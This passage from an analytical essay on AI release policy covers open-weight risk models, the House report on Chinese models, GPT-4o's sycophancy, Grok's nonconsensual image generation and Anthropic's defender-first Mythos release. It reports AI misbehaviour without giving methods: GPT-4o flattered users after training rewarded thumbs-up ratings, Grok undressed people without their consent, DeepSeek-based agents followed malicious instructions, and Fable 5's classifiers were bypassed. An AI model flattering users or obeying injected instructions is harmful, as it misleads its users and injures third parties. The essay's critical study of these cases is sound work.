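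The comparison between attackers and defenders also depends heavily on the assumptions. Even at the baseline rates, release adds more for sophisticated attackers after one year if the model is more than 1.28 times as useful to them as to defenders. Commey's baseline figure is 1.16. Release also adds more for attackers if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do. With substitution rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 82 percent for attackers after a year and 22 percent for defenders.

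Commey then compares four policies: keeping the model hosted, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. He includes broader benefits, such as privacy and competition, and a one-time loss because nobody can recall published copies. Early access for defenders scores slightly higher than the other policies under his baseline assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards is best in 44 percent, early access for defenders in 31 percent, hosting in 18 percent and publishing with almost no safeguards in 7 percent.

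These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. When he widens the ranges, hosting is best in 32 percent of cases and publishing with safeguards in 33 percent. Hosting is also best more often when casual misuse is severe, rising from 2.5 percent of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range to 38 percent in the highest.

Safeguards do well in the model even though experts can remove them. The baseline assumes that they deter 62 percent of casual misuse and make the AI 13 percent less useful to defenders. The result is a good argument against the claim that removable safeguards are pointless, but it depends on those two assumptions.

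Nobody has measured most of the quantities in the model, including how long attackers or defenders take to find a substitute. Users must also supply their own figure for the harm a catastrophe would cause. Someone who thinks a release could help a small group start a pandemic will enter a very large figure, and the result will then favor keeping the weights private whatever the other numbers are.

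### Too closed or too open

A developer compares its own profits under each policy, which can lead it to the wrong choice in either direction. Take one company that lives on subscriptions and another that lives on advertising, with these invented figures:

| | Profit | Users' surplus | Effect on others | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription company hosts | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Subscription company publishes | 5 | 60 | −10 | 55 |
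| Advertising company hosts | 2 | 30 | −2 | 30 |
| Advertising company publishes | 6 | 35 | −30 | 11 |

The subscription company hosts its model because publishing would cost it 15 in profit, even though society would be 15 better off. The advertising company publishes because it gains 4 when other firms build on its model, but society loses 19.

Liability could correct the advertising company's choice. If the company had to pay for even a fifth of the harm, it would earn nothing from publishing (6 − 6) but still earn 1.6 from hosting. Liability would not help the people who would have used the subscription company's weights, and it would make that company even less willing to publish. A government that wanted those people to benefit would have to pay for it, for instance by funding an open model.

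### When one release is enough

Developers could publish too often even if they all ignored profit and cared only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members can each take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, one overoptimistic member is enough to cause the harm.

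If N developers could each publish a similar dangerous model, and each independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten developers and a 10 percent chance of error for each, that is about 65 percent. Once one developer publishes, anyone can copy the weights, so the others' caution makes little difference.

The formula assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a release would be closer to 10 percent. Commercial pressure raises that chance, because a developer that stands to gain from a release has a reason to read doubtful results favourably.

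Bostrom and colleagues suggest that when any member of a group can act alone, the members should share their evidence and, if they still disagree, require more evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, a single decision-maker should act whenever the estimated value of acting is above zero, but each of four decision-makers should act only if their estimate is at least as large as the typical error. A developer following this advice would treat its rivals' reluctance to publish their models' weights as evidence that it had missed something.

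The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If ten parties must all approve a beneficial release, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that someone blocks it is also 65 percent. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council as an example, since any of its five permanent members can block a resolution. A company has the same problem if its lawyers, security staff and safety researchers can each stop a release, and so would an international body that needed unanimous consent.

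At present, any capable developer can publish a model's weights, and no other developer can stop it. American chip controls may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but they can't prevent a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. If one developer wrongly withholds a useful model, another may publish something similar, but nobody can correct a mistaken release in the same way.

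*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies to this argument that people who acted alone have often done much good, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It also quotes a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that it is "not at all clear" their principle would have helped historically. Social pressure already discourages people from acting alone, so a further rule against it could suppress useful dissent. This is a strong objection to a general rule of conformity, but it is weaker for a model that could help people build weapons, and the critique accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution.

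### Measuring the added risk

Developers often defend a release by arguing that people can already get similar help elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this defence into a test of marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that from hosted models, search engines and other tools people can already use.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' test for marginal risk, the risk that open weights add to what already exists. An analyst first describes a specific threat, such as criminals using a model to write fraudulent emails. The analyst then establishes how serious that threat already is without open models, and how well existing defences such as spam filters cope with it. The last three steps are to look for evidence that open weights make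 the threat worse, assess how hard it would be to defend against the increase, and state the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research of the time was too weak to determine the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Many studies had shown that a model could help with something harmful but had not checked whether other tools helped just as much.

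The American government took a similar position in July 2024. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. That conclusion was reasonable six months before DeepSeek published R1, but the models the report covered were far weaker than those of 2026.

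Marginal risk can also mislead when developers release models one after another. Suppose each of ten releases adds 2 units of harm to what was possible after the previous one. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they add 20. A developer may also argue that someone else would soon publish a similar model. In the ten-developer example, each can expect a 61 percent chance that at least one of the other nine will publish. If all ten use this as an excuse to publish, the model will certainly come out, even if all ten think it is harmful.

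Users also keep changing a model after its release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that later retraining can weaken safeguards further, so a comparison on release day doesn't establish how much harm will follow. It recommends new evaluations when specified changes occur. These would help defenders prepare, but the developer couldn't withdraw the published model even if it proved more dangerous than expected.

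The American security think tank CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese models by their absolute capabilities rather than by how far they trail American ones. Comparing models is useful to a developer deciding whether to publish, because it shows what the release would add. But a hospital protecting its network needs to know what attackers can do, and it hardly matters which model they use.

### Evidence from 2026

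The gap between open-weight and hosted models has narrowed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. The institute also estimated the cost of a long simulated attack on a computer network at $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

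These prices would help a poorly funded defender as much as an attacker. They are advertised prices for using the model and exclude the cost of skilled staff and of getting into a real target, as Commey points out. The longer tests also covered only a handful of simulated networks. Releasing a model's weights can add risk even when an equally capable hosted model already exists, because the hosted model may refuse to help an attacker or its provider may close the attacker's account.

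The newest models may have narrowed the gap further. The House committees report that in September 2026 an American developer compared Zhipu's latest open-weight model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. The developer found the two about equally good at building complete cyberattacks autonomously. American developers compete with Zhipu and might gain from restrictions on it, but the US standards agency NIST also called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far.

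There is already some evidence that open models can play a part in serious crimes. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a freely available Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. To work out the marginal risk, we would also need to know whether the attacker could have done the same with another model, or with older hacking tools and more time.

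The benefits are easier to document, though nobody has calculated their total. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called Qwen "fast and cheap". Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi and said the model matched leading American systems at a lower cost.

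Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer for these models. In the welfare sum, the American companies and their customers received a surplus. A developer that cared only about sales to such users would have had no reason to publish its models.

### The House chairs' objections

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, argue that Beijing is subsidising Chinese open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them. Their report of 20 November 2026 followed a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of the models. They accept that the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the same price.

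The chairs' main comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment makers. American carriers bought their equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to create a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs say AI models would be harder to trace, because people can rename them and build them into other products. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery says companies will ignore security to save money upfront. If a breach would also hurt their customers, that choice creates an ordinary externality.

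The comparison with Huawei exaggerates how much users of a downloaded model depend on its developer. A Chinese developer can't switch off a model that Airbnb runs on American computers, and the chairs themselves say that replacing a model can take months, much less time than the Huawei programme took. Their concern about hidden behaviour is stronger, because ordinary tests may miss a weakness that appears only in rare circumstances. CNAS reports that agents based on DeepSeek models were 12 times as likely as those based on American models to follow malicious instructions. That is good evidence of poor security, but it doesn't show that anyone put the weakness there deliberately.

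The chairs also accuse Chinese developers of using fake accounts to distil American models. Five days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the White House science adviser said the company may have run a covert platform to do this, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). If the accusation is true, users benefit from cheaper copies now, but American laboratories have less reason to pay for the next advance. Keeping weights private would also protect a developer less than it appears to, since a rival could use the hosted service to copy some of the model's abilities into its own model and then publish that model's weights.

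The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and requiring companies to keep a list of the AI components in their products. The chairs also want an American open-weight programme, which could preserve the low prices and reduce the dependence on China. But an attacker could strip the safeguards from an American model just as cheaply, so whoever ran the programme would still have to decide which models were too dangerous to publish.

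## GPT-4o, Grok's image editor, and who bore the harm

A company that hosts its own model can change or withdraw it within days. Two consumer products from 2025 and 2026 show what makes a company do so. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flattered its users. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, let people make sexualised pictures of others without their consent.

Most of the harm from Grok's images fell on people who were neither buying nor selling the product, so it was an externality. GPT-4o is instead a reason to doubt that consumer surplus measures benefit, because people can value a product that is bad for them.

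### How OpenAI trained a model to flatter

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year when OpenAI rolled out a new version on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company expected people to notice little difference and made no announcement. But the new version was sycophantic, meaning it praised users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model went as far as "fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

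To train a chatbot, OpenAI has it write answers to a prompt, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

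In an invented example, a user plans to quit a job to sell home-made candles, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while the flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the ratings count for a fifth of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training makes the model flatter more.

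OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

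OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". In its first public explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But even in a few days the flawed model could reach many people, since the product had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company promised to start testing for sycophancy and to block future launches over a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good. This was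 sensible, since the user trial had favoured the flawed model, but OpenAI was still the only one judging whether it kept the promise.

### Why a thumbs-up can mislead

People rate an answer before they see the results of acting on it. Someone encouraged to send their sister an angry message may press thumbs-up at once and regret the message a week later, but that regret never reaches the training data.

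Flattery also makes praise less informative. Suppose half of people's plans are good. A fairly honest chatbot praises 90 percent of the good plans and 30 percent of the bad ones, so a plan it praises has a 75 percent chance of being good. A flattering chatbot praises 95 percent of the good plans and 90 percent of the bad ones, so its praise raises the chance from 50 percent to only 51. Users may well prefer the flattering chatbot anyway, because it praises them more often.

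Researchers tested the effects of chatbot flattery in controlled experiments with 1,604 people. In one experiment, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. Those who were flattered became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. But Platformer reports that when a chatbot endorsed people's behaviour, they rated its responses more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to ask it for advice again. The researchers wrote of "perverse incentives" for users to rely on chatbots and for chatbots to flatter them.

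The experiments measured what people said they would do after a short conversation, not whether they later made up with anyone. Still, they are good evidence that a company can't use ratings alone to tell helpful advice from harmful advice. They also show that flattery affects people other than the company and its customer, since the other person in the quarrel may not get an apology.

### Loneliness and distress among users

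The effects of months of chatbot use are harder to establish. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. They registered their plan in advance, assigned participants to text or voice versions and to different kinds of conversation, and asked about loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less.

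The researchers did not control how long people used ChatGPT, however, so this result doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial also couldn't compare using it with not using it. A company could test the effect of heavy use by randomly offering some willing users a lower daily limit and comparing them with the other willing users months later.

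OpenAI has much more data than any outside researcher. In October 2025 it published estimates of how many users show signs of serious trouble in a given week:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Per million users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 |

If the rates had stayed the same while ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion weekly users, about 1.8 million people a week would now show signs of suicidal planning. These numbers are weak evidence of how much harm ChatGPT does, because many people have such thoughts without ever using a chatbot, and telling one may make some people safer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how the company detects them can change the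 estimates a lot. The same person can appear in more than one row.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to people in serious difficulty. They found 39 percent fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis and similar conditions, 52 percent fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42 percent fewer in those about emotional reliance. OpenAI chose unusually hard conversations, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Even so, by October 2025 the company had evidence that GPT-4o handled vulnerable people worse than its successor did, and it was still offering GPT-4o to paying customers. It reduced the danger by sending sensitive conversations to safer models.

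Better protection in a crisis need not make a chatbot less popular. OpenAI later added safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In internal tests of everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. Developers therefore have little commercial reason to leave out such a safeguard. They have more reason to keep flattery, because users notice and enjoy it in ordinary conversation.

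### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for paying subscribers, some of whom had grown attached to its people-pleasing style, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. (This was not the version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April, which never came back.)

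On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day and that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone. That percentage probably understates the demand, because most ChatGPT users don't pay and so couldn't choose GPT-4o. Three days before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some people were unhappy enough to start building their own versions.

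These users have a strong argument. They were adults who had tried the alternative and preferred GPT-4o, and they told OpenAI that they used it for creative work and liked its warmth. For a lonely person, an enjoyable conversation is a benefit in itself, and nobody proposes to withdraw novels or television because some people spend too much time on them. OpenAI spoke of "treating adults like adults" in the retirement announcement. A company that removes a product people value because it thinks it knows their interests better can easily be wrong, and its users bear the loss.

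But protest is weak evidence of benefit, because people would also protest at losing something they had come to depend on. Asking the same users again some weeks after the retirement would help show whether they had benefited from the model or just depended on it. The argument from choice is also stronger for some uses than for others. Someone who wants a warm companion and knows that it will agree with everything has made an informed choice, but someone who asks for an honest opinion of a business plan and gets unearned praise has not, because they don't know the praise is unearned. OpenAI has since added controls that let users set the tone in advance. These respect the first person's choice, but they protect the second only if the model can be friendly without endorsing a bad plan.

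In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. In November, other plaintiffs filed seven more suits, four of them over deaths. Raine died two weeks before the April update, so his parents' case concerns GPT-4o's normal behavior, and the rollback did not address the fault they allege. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits when it announced GPT-4o's retirement, and it isn't clear whether they influenced the decision.

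### Pictures of people who never agreed

On 29 December 2025, the social network X, which xAI owns, began showing users a feature for editing photos with Grok, according to The Independent. A user could reply to someone else's photo and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

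Because Grok posted these images publicly, outsiders could count them. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort a large set of images, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated the total from a random sample. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh examined the images from a single day.

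| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3 million in eleven days |
| Oh | One day's output | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | 6,700 an hour |

The results are broadly consistent. Oh's figure comes to about 160,000 images a day, and the estimate by Conger and colleagues to 200,000. The Center's total is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated that there were more than 23,000 in total. Because the sample contained so few, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized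 Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a higher share for young people, 2 percent against the Center's 0.5, but its figure includes everyone who looked 18 or younger, whether or not the image was sexual.

None of these counts measured consent, so the number of victims is uncertain. The Center's definition included swimwear, for example, so its total would include a bikini picture that someone had requested of themselves. But even if only one in ten of the 1.8 million images showed a real woman who hadn't agreed to it, that would be 180,000 images in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for faked sexual content, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

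xAI could argue that other tools for undressing people already existed. That is true, but they didn't post the results under the victim's own photograph, where friends and colleagues could see them. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in November 2026 over images that Grok allegedly posted beneath a photo of her, including some that removed her hijab. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises her complaint, which no court has yet tested. She says she reported the images, after which X hid some of them from her but not from anyone else, and that the police advised her to make her account private. If so, she had to give up part of her own public life to avoid harm from a product she hadn't asked to use.

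The company may have gained from the same images. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever. He didn't mention Grok's images, and other events could have contributed.

### How xAI responded

On 8 January, ten days after the feature appeared, X limited Grok's image-making on the platform to users who paid for premium features. This greatly reduced the number of images, but paying users could still make images that undressed strangers, and the company now earned money from those users.

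On 14 January, X went further and announced that nobody could use Grok's public account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits also did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

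These restrictions would have limited ordinary users very little if xAI had built them in from the start. Conger and colleagues estimate that well over half the images were not sexualised pictures of women, and users could still have made most of those. xAI could have protected the people in the photographs without giving up the product, so this case is much easier to judge than GPT-4o's, where the quality that harmed some users also pleased others.

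*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. European law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year. X had published three such reports, and none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on the site as a "low risk item". Because X assesses its own risks, it was able to leave out the product most likely to cause trouble.

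### Regulators, lawsuits and the EU ban

Within days, Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and some countries blocked Grok. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) notes that some of the bans, most prominently Malaysia's, ended after xAI introduced safety measures.

Formal decisions have taken far longer. The British regulator Ofcom opened its case on 12 January 2026. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, with no findings on whether X had broken the law. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but only after giving it a chance to respond. Grok's own app is harder to regulate because British law gives Ofcom less power over chatbots that are not part of a social network, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands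 scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. The European Commission had not finished its investigation by early December either.

American courts have been no faster. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026, ten months after the uproar. A class action against xAI had grown to five plaintiffs by July, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026). One of them, a minor, alleges that a family member used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from one photograph of her.

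The European Union (EU) responded by banning AI "nudification". Legislators added the ban, the so-called "Grok amendment", to a set of changes to the AI Act that the Commission had proposed in November 2025, before the scandal. Since 2 December 2026, it has covered AI systems designed to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such uses (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). This second category is the relevant one for a general product like Grok. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives abuse detection as an example of an adequate safeguard.

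A rule of this kind addresses the harm better than lawsuits do. A victim may not know who made an image or be able to afford a lawyer, and winning damages two years later doesn't undo the image's spread. The rule makes the developer pay for prevention before anyone is hurt. It also applies to competitors, so a company doesn't lose customers to them by being careful. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

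That advantage depends on enforcement. On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to research reported by NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. One day is too soon to call the ban a failure, but The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are stopping such tools from spreading. Working through these companies may be faster than pursuing each site, since a small site can move abroad more easily than it can replace an app store.

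Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when the Commission had not yet enforced the one it had. She is right that the existing rules already required X to look for such risks. But those rules apply only to very large online platforms, so the new ban adds protection against small nudification sites.

### Why OpenAI acted sooner than xAI

OpenAI reduced the flattery three days after the April update began to reach users, without an order from a court or regulator. The people affected were its own customers, who could see the flattery and complain about it, and the press covered the story. OpenAI also had the previous version ready, so it could easily go back. The same responsiveness led it to restore GPT-4o in August, when the customers who spoke up wanted the model back. User pressure can therefore also prolong faults that users enjoy.

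xAI took ten days to impose its first limit and sixteen to impose a broader one. The people in the photographs weren't the ones using the feature, and those who were using it had no reason to complain. Pressure had to come from the press, from campaigners who counted the images and from governments. Ofcom opened its investigation two days before the broader limits, and some countries had made Grok's return depend on new safeguards. This suggests that the threat of losing a market moved xAI more than the prospect of a fine, though public anger was growing at the same time and may have been enough.

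Outsiders could put that pressure on xAI only because Grok posted its pictures in public. Nobody outside xAI can count the images people make privately in Grok's app, just as only OpenAI can estimate how many ChatGPT users are in distress. For harms of that kind, a regulator would need access to the company's data or would have to test the product by asking it for images it is supposed to refuse.

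## Claude Mythos, given to defenders before the public

OpenAI and xAI changed their products only after people complained. Anthropic tried to act earlier with Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks that the company kept it from the public. Anthropic gave it first to organisations that run or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had an equally good tool. This approach is known as defender-first release.

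### From April to July 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing the model. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

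Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and much of which volunteers maintain. A week later, OpenAI said it was sharing a similar model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, with hundreds of organisations and would soon add thousands more, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026).

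On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, small AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it instead.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both versions, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The order relied on export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

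On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a stricter filter. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

### What the head start achieved

Mozilla's experience is the best evidence that early access helped. Anthropic reported in a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. By the time of the update, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed.

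More detail is available on open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Coopersmith (2026) passed the first public figures on to a security mailing list in May, in a post titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) last updated the figures on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
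| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. In November, 88 percent of reported flaws had no known patch.

That figure overstates the danger, because some of the reports were wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without having an outside security firm check them, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, says that of the 34 Stenberg had analysed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor ones. Anthropic also warns that it misses some patches, since maintainers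 don't always announce them.

Claude tends to overrate how serious a flaw is. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5 percent of them in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3 percent there.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck finds only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Outsiders can't easily settle the difference, because the ledger hides which program a flaw is in until the deadline for fixing it has passed. This secrecy protects people who use the unpatched software, but it also means they have to take Anthropic's word for much of the programme's success.

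VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the company had exaggerated the danger. But attacks would also be rare if the defenders' head start had worked. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to compare these flaws with equally serious ones that others found.

The main obstacle was a shortage of people to check and fix the flaws the models found. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies that scanned their own code with a public model, Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own software, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. In October, Anthropic launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Garrity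 objects that this shifts the checking onto the volunteers Glasswing was supposed to help, although they can choose whether to use the tool.

### Why an equal start can help attackers

Security researchers already give defenders a head start on individual flaws. They tell the software's maker privately and usually wait about 90 days before publishing the details. This protects users only as long as attackers don't find the same flaw, and AI makes finding flaws much easier. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, therefore ask whether developers should give defenders a head start with the AI model itself.

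In their model, a defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack. Once the repair is out, the attacker can also compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated.

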